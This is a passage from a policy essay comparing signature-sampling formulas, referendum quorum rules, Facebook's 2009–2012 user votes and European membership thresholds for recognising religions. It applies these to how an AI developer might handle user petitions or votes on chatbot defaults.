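3. Officials compare the 3,000 with the voter register and find 2,400 valid, or 80%.
4. They apply that rate to the whole petition, which gives 80,000.
5. They divide 100,000 by 3,000 and find that each sampled signature stands for 33.3.
6. They multiply 33.3 by one less than itself, 32.3, to get the weight of a duplicate, about 1,078.
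7. They found two duplicates in the sample, so they subtract 2,156 from 80,000. The estimate is 77,844 valid signatures.

Finding two duplicates in a 3% sample justifies subtracting more than 2,000 signatures, because officials notice a double signer only if both signatures land in the sample. Each signature has a 3% chance of being sampled, so the chance that both are is 3% of 3%, or about one in 1,111. Two catches therefore suggest about 2,222 double signers in the whole petition.

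The correction is 2,156, not 2,222, because of the "one less" in step 6. If officials had already rejected the two extra copies as invalid in step 3, scaling up the sample removed about 67 signatures for those copies. Subtracting the full 2,222 would remove those 67 twice.

The weight of a duplicate depends on the fraction of signatures sampled, not on the size of the petition. In the regulation's example, a county receives 24,034 signatures, samples 722 and also finds two duplicates. The correction is 2,150 signatures, almost the same as before, but it now removes an eighth of the county's estimated valid signatures. Sampling a larger fraction sharply reduces the weight, so a county that checks 500 of 1,000 signatures gives each duplicate a weight of only two.

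Chance also affects the estimate. If 2,222 people had signed the petition of 100,000 signatures twice, officials would find no duplicates in about 14% of samples and five or more in about 5%. The estimate would be 80,000 with no duplicates in the sample and about 74,600 with five. In this example, chance variation in the number of duplicates adds about twice as much uncertainty as chance variation in the share of valid signatures.

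California deals with this uncertainty by leaving a margin around the threshold. A petition fails if the statewide estimate is below 95% of the required number and qualifies if it is above 110%. If the estimate falls in between, officials check every signature. The margin is wider above the threshold, which gives more protection against admitting a petition that fell short than against rejecting one that had enough support. On a petition with a million signatures, however, chance errors are small compared with either margin.

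For an amendment in 2026, 110% of the official threshold was 962,106 signatures. A proposed tax on billionaires exceeded that with an estimated 980,438 valid signatures, according to Political Wire's *Proposed California Billionaire Tax Clears Key Hurdle* (2026). Campaigns have to collect far more than that because many signatures are invalid. One amendment campaign submitted over 1.3 million, and Ballotpedia reports that counties found 78.1% valid on average. A campaign for a statute had a similar rate, 78.7%. At a 78% validity rate, an amendment campaign needs about 1.23 million signatures to qualify by sample, 41% more than the official threshold.

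### Paid collection and forged signatures

To collect 1.3 million signatures in six months, a campaign needs about 7,200 a day. If each volunteer gets 20 in an evening, that takes 360 volunteers every day. California campaigns usually hire professional collectors instead. At $10 a signature, the petition would cost $13 million.

When campaigns can pay people to collect signatures, the number of signatures reflects a campaign's budget as well as its support. A campaign with enough money can qualify almost any proposal that a modest share of passers-by will sign. Signing when a stranger asks outside a supermarket also takes less commitment than seeking out a petition. A short deadline makes budget matter more, because volunteers collect signatures more slowly than paid collectors.

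Paid signatures can still be genuine. Each valid one comes from a voter who agreed to sign, and in California the voters still decide the measure itself. A ban on payment would favour groups that already have many volunteers, such as churches and unions, over people who are scattered or short of time. In *Meyer v. Grant* (1988), the US Supreme Court struck down Colorado's ban because collecting signatures is a form of political speech. The EU requires organisers to publish the name of any sponsor who gives more than €500, and the Commission lowers costs by running a free website where people can sign.

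The danger is greatest when collectors earn money for each signature, because they can earn more by forging some. The Swiss newspaper *Tages-Anzeiger* reported in September 2024 that commercial collectors were suspected of forging thousands of signatures for popular initiatives. The Federal Chancellery, which oversees federal votes, had already filed a criminal complaint in 2022. It said it had no solid evidence that any initiative had reached a vote because of forgeries. Michigan's Bureau of Elections found in 2022 that 36 collectors had submitted at least 68,000 invalid signatures on candidates' petitions, and five Republican candidates for governor lost their places on the ballot.

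Political loyalty alone can motivate people to forge signatures. In 2025, prosecutors in Taiwan accused local workers of the opposition Kuomintang party of copying names from membership lists onto petitions to recall ruling-party legislators. Some of the people named had died. A ban on paying collectors would not have prevented the alleged forgery.

Copied names are hard to detect because they belong to real people. Looking them up in a register catches only those of people who have died or moved away. California officials can compare a signature with the one on the voter's registration record. EU countries do not have to authenticate paper signatures and may check only a random sample of entries. The surest test is to ask some of the people named whether they signed.

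### What transfers to a petition addressed to an AI developer

The European procedure is the closest model for a hearing. A developer could register a petition before anyone signs it, publish the text, and commit to a meeting and a reasoned reply by fixed dates. Registration would also let the developer say early that a request is impossible or outside its control. The Commission similarly refuses to register proposals that are clearly beyond its powers, and it must give reasons.

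These percentages are poorly suited to a large chatbot's user base. If a chatbot has 600 million users, California's 4.0% would require 24 million signatures, Switzerland's 1.8% nearly 11 million, and the European share about 1.7 million. The church discussed earlier, with 3 million members who use the chatbot, could not meet the Californian or Swiss threshold even if every member signed, and it would need signatures from more than half of them to meet the European one.

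A fixed number suits a hearing better, because the work of answering a petition does not depend on how many people use the product. A threshold of 100,000 would require one in 30 of the church's members to sign. *Williams v. Rhodes* also suggests how to choose the number. The Court found that low thresholds in other states had not led to a large number of parties. A developer could start with a low number and raise it only if petitions arrived faster than its staff could answer them.

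The case for a share is stronger when a petition could change the default for everyone, because the number of people affected then matters. But a petition shows only how many people want something, not how many object. States can ask for signatures from a small minority because opponents can usually vote on the proposal afterward. If a developer changed a default based on signatures alone, the people who preferred the old one would have had no say.

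Whether signatures must come from several countries should depend on the request. If a church wants the chatbot to describe its teachings accurately, it doesn't matter that nearly all its members live in one country. If it wants to change the chatbot's default answer about grief worldwide, evidence of support in several countries is relevant. The developer would then need higher per-country minimums than the EU's, or 97% of the signatures could still come from one country.

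Georgia's law survived partly because small parties had other routes to the ballot. A developer's petition rule should likewise leave ordinary channels open for factual corrections. The developer also has the same conflict of interest as the legislators who restricted initiatives, because petitioners may ask for things it does not want to do. Someone outside the company should therefore approve any increase in the threshold.

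Verification is the hardest part for an AI developer to copy. California can compare names with a register of voters, but a developer has only a list of accounts. One person may have several accounts, a family may share one, and someone with enough skill can create them in bulk. Staff could still check a sample of signatures. For a petition with 100,000, they could contact 3,000 signers and ask whether they signed and understood the request. This would catch copied names, which a comparison with the account list would miss.

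California's duplicate correction, however, would be dangerous online because it works when people sign twice but not when they sign dozens of times. Suppose 40 opponents of a petition each sign it 50 times, accounting for 2,000 of its 100,000 signatures. A 3% sample would contain about 29 extra copies of their signatures, and the formula would remove about 31,000 signatures, even though the full petition contains only 1,960 extra copies. A few opponents could therefore disqualify a petition by signing it repeatedly. A developer can avoid this by having a computer search the entire list for repeated accounts before drawing the sample.

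## Quorums and turnout rules

Since a petition does not count opponents, a developer could put a proposed change to a vote. But if few people take part, the result may not reflect what non-voters want. Many states therefore add a quorum to their referendums. Under a turnout quorum, a vote counts only if enough people take part, typically half the electorate. Under an approval quorum, the yes votes must reach a set share of everyone entitled to vote, commonly 25% to 40%. Britain formerly required 40% in ballots on recognising a union.

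*What are the best quorum rules?* (Aguiar-Conraria, Magalhães and Vanberg, 2019) lists three reasons for quorums. A turnout quorum is mainly meant to prevent a decision by so few people that the public does not accept it as legitimate. An approval quorum more directly addresses the fear that an active minority will change the law while the majority does not vote. Lawmakers also use both to protect minorities, by making it harder to pass changes without broad agreement.

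### How staying at home can defeat a proposal

Suppose 100 people are entitled to vote and the turnout quorum is 50. If 45 vote for a proposal and 6 vote against it, turnout is 51 and the proposal passes. If at least two of the opponents stay at home, turnout falls below 50 and the proposal fails. Voting theorists call this the no-show paradox, because the opponents can defeat the proposal only by not voting against it.

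An approval quorum removes the paradox. The 45 supporters would meet a quorum of 40 yes votes and miss a quorum of 46 whether or not the opponents vote, so a no vote can never help the proposal. Opponents who expect the yes side to fall short may still not bother to vote, and their leaders have little reason to publicise the vote, since that might bring out supporters. Abstention also still counts against the proposal, even when abstainers are indifferent or have never heard of the vote.

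A turnout quorum can also reveal how people voted. If most opponents boycott a referendum, neighbours can guess that anyone who enters the polling station supports the change. Aguiar-Conraria and Magalhães (2010), in *How quorum rules distort referendum outcomes*, warn that this exposes voters to social and political pressure.

Italy's referendums of 8 and 9 June 2025 had a quorum that required more than half of about 51 million eligible voters to take part. Four questions concerned labour law, and the fifth would have cut the residence requirement for citizenship from ten years to five. Only about 15 million people took part, so all five proposals failed, although almost nine in ten voters backed the labour proposals and about 65% backed the citizenship one. Parties in the governing coalition had encouraged abstention, and the prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, went to her polling station but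 did not take the ballot papers. The result does not show what most Italians wanted, because nobody can separate the opponents who stayed away on purpose from the people who were not interested.

Taiwan used an approval quorum in its 23 August 2025 referendum on restarting the Maanshan nuclear power plant. About 4.34 million people voted yes and 1.51 million voted no, a 74% majority. But the yes votes had to reach a quarter of the electorate, about 5 million, and the proposal failed by roughly 660,000 votes. Voting no could not help the proposal pass, whereas in Italy every no vote brought the proposals closer to Italy's quorum.

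Taiwan's rule would have treated Italy's labour and citizenship proposals differently. A quarter of Italy's electorate is about 12.8 million people. Each labour proposal received around 13 million yes votes, close to that threshold, while the citizenship proposal received just under 10 million. The comparison is rough because more opponents would probably have voted if abstaining had not helped defeat the proposals.

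### What research finds about turnout

*Quorum and Turnout in Referenda* (Herrera and Mattozzi, 2010) models mathematically why a turnout quorum can lower turnout. One party wants a reform and the other opposes it. Each decides how much to spend on getting its supporters to vote, without knowing how many supporters it has. Any level of support for the reform, from 0% to 100%, is equally likely. In the paper's numerical example, winning is worth 4 units to each party, and a party that spends x units brings out a fraction 1 − e^−x of its supporters.

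| Turnout quorum | Spending against reform | Spending for reform | Expected turnout | Chance that reform passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, or below 16% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 50% | 50% |
| 25% | 0 | 0.96 | 31% | 59% |
| 40% | 0 | 1.19 | 35% | 43% |
| Above 49% | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

With a 40% quorum, the party against reform spends nothing and hopes turnout will be too low. The reform party's spending brings out about 70% of its supporters. On average they make up half the population, so expected turnout is 35%. The vote reaches the quorum only if supporters make up more than about 57% of the population, which happens 43% of the time. Without a quorum, expected turnout would be 50%, above the 40% the rule was meant to secure. Herrera and Mattozzi call this the quorum paradox.

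A lower quorum can have the opposite effect, allowing a reform to pass even when most people oppose it. At 25%, the party against reform still boycotts the vote, but the boycott can fail because the reform party needs the support of only about 41% of the population to reach the quorum.

Lawmakers can also use the model to choose a quorum. If they want opponents to boycott only votes that would have drawn less than 40% turnout anyway, they should set the quorum at about 12%. More generally, the quorum should be less than half of the turnout they are aiming for. The exact figures depend on the model's assumption that people vote only when a party mobilises them, so they are a poor guide to a particular referendum, but the incentive to boycott does not depend on those figures.

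Herrera and Mattozzi cite data showing a similar pattern in real votes. Oregon introduced a 50% turnout quorum for local property-tax measures in 1997, and 141 of 1,117 measures failed because of it. Half of those 141 would have passed even if enough extra people had turned out to meet the quorum and all of them had voted no.

*Referendum design, quorum rules and turnout* (Aguiar-Conraria and Magalhães, 2010) compared all referendums held from 1970 to 2007 in the countries that then belonged to the European Union. A turnout quorum raised abstention by more than ten percentage points, while approval quorums had no such effect. Countries that use turnout quorums may differ from the others in ways that also affect turnout, so an experiment is a useful check.

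Aguiar-Conraria, Magalhães and Vanberg ran a voting experiment with 216 students in Heidelberg. The students voted in groups of nine over 48 rounds, and a computer assigned each of them to support either change or the status quo. Those who voted lost a random number of points but earned 25 for taking part, which stood in for a sense of civic duty. When supporters of the status quo expected to be in a slight minority, they voted about 46% of the time without a quorum and 25% of the time with a turnout quorum of four. With an approval quorum of three, they voted 43% of the time, which was not statistically significantly different from the rate without a quorum.

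The turnout quorum also made the less popular side 4 to 11 percentage points more likely to win, whichever side that was. The approval quorum raised the status quo's chance of winning by 4 percentage points in every case. This is the best evidence for choosing an approval quorum over a turnout quorum, although one vote matters far more in a group of nine than in a country.

In an earlier experiment by Aguiar-Conraria, Magalhães and Vanberg (2015), both kinds of quorum reduced turnout and led to boycotts, though the approval quorum did so less. That experiment did not reward people for taking part. Few users are likely to feel a civic duty to vote on a chatbot's default answers, so a developer should expect results closer to those of the earlier experiment.

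The 2019 experiment also tested a rejection quorum, under which a proposal fails if enough people vote against it, even when more vote for it. With a rejection quorum of four in a group of nine, opponents had a reason to vote. But when four members opposed a change and five supported it, the status quo's chance of winning rose from 34% to 52%. A rejection quorum is therefore much better suited to changes that could seriously harm a minority than to ordinary decisions.

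### The Venice Commission's advice

The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, recommends against both turnout and approval quorums in its *Revised Code of Good Practice on Referendums* (2022). It makes an exception for approval quorums on matters of fundamental constitutional significance, such as secession, where it also accepts a requirement for more than a simple majority of the votes cast.

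The Venice Commission illustrates its objection to turnout quorums with an electorate in which 48% support a proposal, 5% oppose it and 47% intend to abstain. With a quorum of half the electorate, the 5% can defeat the proposal by staying at home. If they also stay out of the campaign, fewer people may hear about the vote. The Commission adds that officials may be tempted to falsify the turnout.

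It objects to approval quorums because they can make change too difficult, and because a clear majority that misses the quorum will feel cheated of its victory. Taiwan's 74% majority is an example. But without any quorum, a handful of voters could decide for everyone, which is a greater danger in an online vote that most users never notice than in a national referendum. *Ensuring a Representative Referendum Outcome* (Zwart, 2010) shows that a quorum could in theory make the result match the preference of the whole population, but only under assumptions too unrealistic for practical use.

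### Facebook's user votes

Facebook came closer than any other large technology company to letting its users decide its rules. In February 2009, a change to its terms of service allowed it to keep using people's information after they had left. About 150,000 users joined a protest group, and Facebook withdrew the change. It then promised users a say in future changes to its main policy documents.

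*A Democracy called Facebook?*, by Engelmann, Grossklags and Papakyriakopoulos, describes Facebook's system for voting on policy changes. Facebook published a proposed change and invited comments, at first for 30 days. If more than 7,000 users commented, all users had a week to vote for either the old documents or the new ones. The vote was binding only if more than 30% of active users (those who had logged on in the previous 30 days) took part. If turnout was lower, the result was advisory and the company decided.

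| Vote | Votes cast | Result | Votes needed to bind Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | About 600,000 | 74% for the new documents | About 60 million |
| June 2012 | 342,632 | 87% for the old documents | About 270 million |
| December 2012 | 668,872 | 88% for the old documents | About 318 million |

Facebook adopted the new documents after all three votes. In 2009 it skipped the comment stage and asked users to approve new governing documents, including the voting system itself. Turnout was about 0.3%, far below the 30% threshold, so the result was only advisory, but the company followed it. According to ABC News' *Facebook To Adopt New Governing Documents*, the company also said it would consider lowering the threshold. It had not lowered it by 2012, when the number of users had more than quadrupled.

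Only two of the 11 later proposals attracted enough comments for a vote. A campaign by the Austrian law student Max Schrems secured the June 2012 vote on changes to Facebook's privacy rules. The Benton Institute's *Results of the Facebook Site Governance Vote* reproduces the company's announcement that 297,883 people had voted to keep the existing documents. Facebook called the 342,632 participants a "tiny fraction" of its more than 900 million users and adopted the changes.

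On 21 November 2012, Facebook proposed to end the votes. Elliot Schrage, a Facebook vice president, wrote in *Proposed Updates to our Governing Documents* (2012) that the comment trigger rewarded the quantity of comments over quality. He also gave as reasons that the company now had over a billion users, was publicly traded and answered to regulators around the world. Facebook would keep a seven-day comment period and let users send questions to its privacy chief.

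The complaint about quality had some basis. The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog noted that the terms required "substantive" comments, but Engelmann and colleagues found many copied messages among 5,269 comments from around the time of the final vote. Some of these repeated a demand from Schrems's campaign. Others were declarations, with no legal effect, that Facebook could not use the writer's data. Facebook could have removed duplicates or replaced the comments with a petition without ending users' right to vote, since the votes themselves did not cause the problem.

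Facebook's last vote ran from 3 to 10 December. Of the 668,872 people who took part, 589,141 voted to keep the existing documents and 79,731 voted for the new ones. Turnout was 0.06% of about 1.06 billion active users, which was 317,331,128 participants short of the quorum. The next day, Schrage announced in *Our Site Governance Vote* that Facebook would adopt the changes, and the voting system ended.

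Facebook could impose new terms if a vote missed its quorum, whereas an Italian referendum that misses its quorum leaves the old law in force. *Characterizing referenda with quorums via strategy proofness* describes a rule similar to Facebook's in some Dutch local referendums, where the city council votes on the issue if turnout is too low. But Dutch residents elect their council, while Facebook gained from low turnout and also wrote the proposals, designed the ballot and sent out the notices.

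### Indifferent users or an impossible rule

ABC News' *Facebook Vote Ends, Along With Your Right to Vote on Facebook* (2012) concluded that many users did not care about their right to vote. Facebook's account supports this view. Schrage wrote that the company had told users about the vote by email and in their news feeds, and that the press had covered it widely. Voting was free and took place on a site people already used.

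Others argued that the rule could never have been met. Engadget's *Facebook asks users to vote on future of voting system* (2012) noted that 300 million votes was more than twice the number cast in that year's US presidential election. It also wrongly stated that all 300 million had to be votes against the change, when votes for either side counted towards the 30%. Schaeffer's *Your Voice–Your Vote?* (2012), written during the June vote, reported that Facebook was notifying only the 2 million people who followed its governance page. If all of them had voted, turnout would still have been about 0.2%.

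The ballot was also hard to use. Schaeffer complained that voters had to compare two long documents without a summary of the differences, and Engelmann and colleagues note that users could only accept or reject a whole package. In December, some users found Facebook's notice in a spam folder after voting had closed. One user spent six days telling friends about the vote and reported that over 99% of them hadn't known about it. Facebook announced the proposal the day before Thanksgiving and opened voting 12 days later, whereas the Venice Commission recommends at least four weeks between calling a referendum and holding it.

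Facebook had better ways to promote its own ballot. Engelmann and colleagues cite an experiment on 61 million Facebook users during the 2010 US congressional elections, in which messages showing people that their friends had voted had a significant effect on turnout. Facebook did not use similar messages for its own ballot.

Better publicity would probably have raised turnout, but not to 30%. The December vote needed about 475 times as many participants as it got. Most people have little interest in a free website's terms of service, and many would have ignored even a prominent notice. Indifference helps explain the low turnout, but it does not explain why Facebook kept a quorum that no vote had come close to meeting. After the first vote, the company had good evidence that 30% was unrealistic.

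eWeek's *Facebook to End User Voting on Privacy Policies* observed that as the site grew, the 7,000 comments needed to trigger a vote became easier to collect, while the 30% turnout needed to make it binding became harder to reach. A binding vote needed about 8,600 times as many people as the trigger in 2009, and about 45,000 times as many by December 2012.

The vote does not show whether the other billion users agreed with the company or with its opponents. *88% of Facebook Users Oppose Changes to Privacy Policy and Voting Rights* (2012), from the US privacy group EPIC, has a mistaken headline, because the 88% is a share of voters, who chose to take part and may have been unusually worried about privacy. A random survey of the others could have shown whether they knew about the vote and what they wanted. Côrte-Real and Pereira (2002) recommend deciding how to interpret abstention before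 deriving the voting rule from that interpretation. Facebook in effect interpreted abstention as leaving the choice to the company.

The 2009 protest achieved more than the December 2012 vote, though it had only a quarter as many supporters. Facebook was free to give way both times, but in 2012 the 30% turnout rule gave it a ready reason not to, because it could describe 589,141 objections as insufficient turnout.

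### Whom to count in a vote on AI defaults

Whether a similar vote on an AI system met a quorum would depend heavily on which users were counted as eligible. Suppose a developer asks whether its chatbot's default answer about grief should mention faith. The chatbot has 1.5 billion registered accounts and 600 million users active in the last 30 days, of whom 30 million have asked about grief in the past year. Two million of those 30 million vote, 1.3 million in favour and 700,000 against.

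| Denominator | Number | Turnout | Votes needed at 30% | Votes needed at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registered accounts | 1.5 billion | 0.13% | 450 million | 75 million |
| Active users | 600 million | 0.33% | 180 million | 30 million |
| Affected users | 30 million | 6.7% | 9 million | 1.5 million |

Under Facebook's 30% rule, the vote would be advisory whichever denominator the developer used, so the developer could still adopt or reject the proposal. A 5% turnout quorum would make the vote binding only if the denominator were the number of affected users.

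Registered accounts are the worst choice, because many belong to people who have left or who have more than one. If the developer deleted 500 million dormant accounts, the 5% quorum would fall from 75 million votes to 50 million, although nobody's opinion had changed. Active users are a better measure of who is available to vote, but their number depends on the period counted. A quorum based on daily users would be much lower than one based on monthly users.

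Affected users have the most direct interest in the answer, but to identify them the developer would have to search private conversations for signs of bereavement, which many users would find intrusive. The count would also leave out believers who stopped asking because the answers ignored their faith, and everyone who will lose someone next year. Active users are therefore the fairer denominator for a default that almost anyone may need one day, with a much lower quorum than Facebook's. Affected users make more sense when a question, such as how the chatbot describes a particular church's teachings, concerns a smaller group whose members can identify themselves.

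A developer that wants a quorum should require a minimum number of yes votes, whichever denominator it chooses, so that opponents cannot defeat a proposal by staying away. In the example, an approval quorum of 0.2% of active users would require 1.2 million yes votes, and the proposal would pass with 1.3 million. This minimum would not protect the vote from fake accounts, which some online communities guard against with supermajorities. Before voting opens, the developer should also publish the denominator and the period.

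## Minimum membership for recognising religions

States that recognise religions count a group's members to decide whether to give it a lasting legal status, whereas a quorum counts people only for a single vote. The most basic status is legal personality, which lets a group own a building, sign contracts and go to court in its own name. Many European states give some religions further benefits, such as tax relief, public money, and the right to teach in state schools or minister in prisons. They usually arrange these benefits in tiers and require more members for the higher ones.

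### Why states count members

Austria explained its rule to the European Court of Human Rights in *Religionsgemeinschaft der Zeugen Jehovas and Others v. Austria* (2008), a case brought by the Jehovah's Witnesses. It argued that a religion needs enough members to survive and to carry out the duties of full recognition, such as organising and supervising religious lessons in schools. Forty followers may be sincere, but they would struggle to train teachers and write a curriculum for a whole country.

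Hungary was more worried about fraud. Under its 1990 law, a religious community with just over 100 members could register as a church, and by the end of 2011 the country had 406 of them. In *Magyar Keresztény Mennonita Egyház and Others v. Hungary* (2014), the government complained of a "Church business", in which people founded churches only to collect state subsidies for schools and social care, or for personal gain. A higher membership minimum makes this harder, because the founders have to find or invent more believers. But it doesn't stop a large fraudulent church, which an audit of the subsidies might catch.

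Neither argument has much force against a group that only wants to own its chapel, since it takes no public money and does not teach in schools. This is the main reason for having tiers of recognition, under which a state can give basic status to almost any group and keep stricter conditions for benefits that cost money or carry public duties.

### Austria's three levels

In Austria, any group of more than two people with a nonprofit purpose can apply to become an ordinary association, according to the US State Department's *2023 Report on International Religious Freedom*. An association can own property and sign contracts, but it cannot offer pastoral care in hospitals or prisons.

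To become a registered confessional community, a group needs at least 300 members and a written doctrine that differs from that of every religion already registered or recognised. Donations to a registered community's charitable work are tax-deductible. Eleven groups have this status, including the Bahá'ís, Hindus, Sikhs and Seventh-day Adventists.

The highest status is that of a recognised religious society, which requires a membership of 0.2% of the population. With 8.9 million inhabitants, that is about 17,800 people, or 59 times the number for the tier below. The group must also have existed for long enough. The current law, quoted in *Föderation der Aleviten Gemeinden in Österreich v. Austria* (2024), another judgment of the European Court of Human Rights, offers three ways to show this:

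- The group has existed in Austria for 20 years, ten of them in organised form and five as a registered confessional community.
- It belongs to an international religion at least 100 years old and has been active in Austria in organised form for ten years.
- It belongs to an international religion at least 200 years old.

In return, the government pays for lessons in the society's faith at state schools, exempts its places of worship from property tax and gives it more control over its internal affairs. In 2008, recognised societies could also hold non-voting seats on regional education boards, which gave them something close to a permanent right to be heard.

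Austria has 16 recognised religious societies. The 0.2% rule dates from a 1998 law, and bodies that were already recognised kept their status. By the usual count, only the Jehovah's Witnesses and the Alevis have passed the new test, and the other 14 never had to. At least one of those 14, the Coptic Orthodox Church, was not recognised before 1998. It has been present in Austria since 1976 and gained recognition in 2003 through a special law.

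Many of the exempt societies would fail the 0.2% membership test. The Austrian Parliament's *Textgegenüberstellung*, which sets the wording of a government bill beside the law it was to amend, lists the grounds on which a minister must withdraw recognition. They include misuse of income and a year without functioning leadership, but not a fall in membership. Under an earlier draft, failure to meet any condition for recognition, including the membership threshold, would have been a ground for withdrawal. The minister would have had to withdraw recognition from every society recognised under the general law of 1874 except the Jehovah's Witnesses. The exempt societies therefore do not have to stay above the threshold that new groups must meet.

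A percentage threshold also requires more members as the population grows. The rule required about 16,000 members in 2008, so a community with 17,000 would have qualified then but would fall short now.

### The Czech Republic and Slovakia

Taylorian (2026), in *Recognition & Registration of Religions in Austria, Czechia, Hungary & Slovakia*, describes two neighbouring systems that use very different numbers.

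| Status | Members | Share of population | Waiting period | Main benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, confessional community | 300 | 0.003% | None | Pastoral care in prisons and hospitals |
| Austria, religious society | About 17,800 | 0.2% | Up to 20 years | Publicly funded school lessons, property tax exemption |
| Czech Republic, first tier | 300 adults | 0.003% | None | Legal existence as a religion |
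| Czech Republic, second tier | About 10,000 | 0.1% | 10 years after registration | Marriages, school teaching, prison and military chaplains |
| Slovakia, registered religion | 50,000 adults | About 0.9% | None | Legal status, annual subsidy, religious schools |

Slovakia has the highest threshold in the table, and it applies to initial registration. A religion with 20,000 adult members could register in the Czech Republic at once and qualify for the second tier ten years later, but in Slovakia it would have no legal status as a religion. Older Slovak groups that registered under easier rules have kept their benefits. In March 2023 the Slovak parliament failed to pass a proposal to admit groups with fewer than 50,000 adherents.

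### The two Strasbourg judgments

The Jehovah's Witnesses first asked Austria for recognition in 1978. The ministry maintained that it did not have to give them a formal decision, and Austria's Constitutional Court and Administrative Court each declined to take the case. The Witnesses gained legal personality in July 1998 as a registered confessional community. They applied for full recognition the same month, and the minister refused because the law then required ten years of registration first.

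The European Court of Human Rights found that the 20 years without legal personality had violated the Witnesses' freedom of religion. They had set up auxiliary associations in the meantime, but the Court held that these did not make up for the delay.

The Court also held that the further ten-year wait was discriminatory. A state that creates a privileged status must give all religious groups "a fair opportunity to apply" and must use its criteria without discrimination. The Court could accept a waiting period for a new and unknown group, because officials need time to see how it behaves, but it saw little justification for one for a religion long established in Austria and abroad. Austria had also weakened its argument by recognising the Copts only five years after they registered. Austria later cut the required registration period from ten years to five.

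The Court did not decide whether 0.2% was too high, because the minister had relied only on the waiting period. The Witnesses had enough members anyway. They described themselves as the fifth largest religious community in Austria and argued that most of the recognised societies were too small to meet the rule. If they were right about those societies, that casts doubt on the government's argument that a religion needs 0.2% of the population to organise school lessons.

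In Hungary, churches lost a status they already had. A law that took effect in January 2012 recognised only 14 of the country's 406 churches, later 32, and turned the rest into associations. A group that wanted its status back needed 1,000 signatures and had to have existed for 100 years internationally or 20 years in Hungary. Parliament then voted on each case. The Venice Commission, an advisory body, said that outsiders could not tell how Parliament had settled on the 32 churches within a few days. Tax records, which show how many people donate part of their income tax to each church, did not fully support the choice either, because the 32 recognised churches were not the 32 with the most donors.

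The European Court of Human Rights accepted that Hungary was entitled to fight fraud, but found that it had violated freedom of association, read in the light of freedom of religion. The court restated its reasons in a 2016 judgment in the same case. Hungary had removed the churches' status altogether when it could have taken milder measures, set up a "politically tainted" procedure for regaining it, and treated the applicants worse than the churches it favoured.

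By the time of the 2014 judgment, Hungary had replaced the 1,000-signature requirement with a minimum membership of 0.1% of the population, roughly ten times as many people. It has since moved to a four-tier system. Taylorian reports that taxpayers can direct 1% of their income tax to a community in any tier, but only communities in the top two tiers receive an extra state subsidy, and entry to the highest still depends on a vote in parliament.

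### Numbers, waits and exemptions

Some critics object to counting members at all. A belief does not deserve more protection because more people hold it, and individuals' freedom of belief does not depend on the size of their group. Taylorian argues that registration should serve only limited administrative purposes, such as letting a group own property. Counting also disadvantages some faiths because of their theology. The Venice Commission pointed out to Hungary that some religions consist of independent congregations, each of which would have to collect 1,000 signatures by itself.

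This objection is convincing for legal personality, which Austria gives to associations of three people. It is less convincing for subsidies and school lessons, where a state has to divide limited money and the number of believers is relevant.

The Venice Commission's 2004 guidelines, drawn up with experts from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), advise that "high minimum membership requirements should not be allowed" for legal personality, but do not define "high". In its 2012 opinion on Hungary, the Commission found a requirement of 1,000 signatures in a country of 10 million, or 0.01% of the population, acceptable as long as groups that fell short could still obtain legal personality. Slovakia's requirement is about 90 times that share and controls legal status itself, so it is very hard to reconcile with this advice. Austria's 0.2% is less clearly at odds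 with it, because it governs only the top tier and the Commission noted that Austria's Constitutional Court had upheld a threshold higher than Hungary's.

In the same opinion, the Commission criticised long waiting periods much more harshly, calling the requirement of 100 years abroad or 20 years in Hungary excessive, even for privileges. The Hungarian applicants explained that the rule excluded virtually all new religious movements, because such movements could hardly form before communist rule ended, little more than 20 years earlier.

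A membership minimum may permanently exclude a group that could satisfy a waiting period. Randall (2025) reports in *Evangelical concern over Austria aired* that evangelical alliances called Austria's requirements "an insurmountable hurdle for new religious communities" in 2025. They cited both the 0.2% rule and a ten-year registration period, although the law now requires only five years. The membership rule is the larger obstacle. A community of 5,000 growing by 3% a year would need about 43 years to reach the required 17,800, even if Austria's population stayed the same.

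Exemptions for established bodies are unfair to newcomers, but abolishing them can be worse. If Austria applied the 0.2% rule to everyone, its small recognised societies would lose their status, much as churches did in Hungary. The 2004 guidelines accept laws that reflect a religion's historical role, provided that states do not use history to justify discrimination, and caution against making existing bodies register again under new criteria.

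A state can avoid both problems by lowering the membership requirement for newcomers. If a society with 5,000 members runs its school lessons well, a religion does not need 17,800 members to do the same, and 5,000 would be a better threshold for everyone.

### How officials count believers

Under Austrian law, applicants prove their membership with census data, or with "other suitable" proof when census data is insufficient. Census data has the advantage that applicants do not collect it themselves. But the census questions on religion must be detailed enough to distinguish a small faith from a larger one. The count also includes people who identify with the religion but have no connection with the applying organisation.

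The result depends heavily on how membership is defined. Government estimates for 2021 put Catholics at 55.2% of Austria's population, while ACN International's *Austria* puts practising Catholics at 3%. The difference doesn't affect the Catholic Church's status, but a similar one could easily decide whether a small religion reaches the 0.2% minimum.

A group can easily produce its own membership roll, but outsiders will find it hard to check. A signed declaration is better evidence because it shows that a particular person supports a particular application, but officials can handle declarations badly. In the 2024 case, a federation of Alevi associations submitted declarations from more than 300 people, with addresses and copies of identity cards, and a list of some 4,000 further names. The Vienna Administrative Court then asked which declarations were still valid. The federation replied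 that it could not review 335 pages in five working days, but offered to bring at least 300 supporters to court. When 600 came to a hearing in January 2019, the judge heard none of them, although questioning 30 chosen at random would have taken an afternoon.

Some rules also limit who counts toward the minimum. A 1997 bill in the Austrian Parliament required 300 residents who belonged to no other registered or recognised religion. This prevents two religions from counting the same person, but it also excludes anyone who follows two traditions and any supporter of a breakaway group who has not yet formally left their old church.

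Declarations reduce members' privacy. Slovakia requires 50,000 adults from a religious minority that has no legal status yet to give the state their names, addresses and religion. If only 60% of a religion's members are willing to sign, it needs about 83,000 members to collect 50,000 signatures, so in practice the threshold is highest for groups whose members have the most to fear from signing.

Such fears can be reasonable even in a democracy. In 2021 Austria introduced a public "Islam Map" of Muslim institutions in the name of transparency, and Muslim groups worried that extremists would use it to find targets. A list of individual believers would be much more sensitive.

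### Deciding whether a group is distinct

The Alevi federation's main difficulty was proving that its faith was a separate religion. Alevis disagree about whether their faith belongs to Islam. The federation, which claimed to represent more than 6,000 followers, was preparing its application with the ministry when one of its member associations, in Vienna, applied first. The Vienna association called itself Islamic. Austria's official Islamic body objected to this, and the minister refused the application on the ground that a recognised society for Islam already existed.

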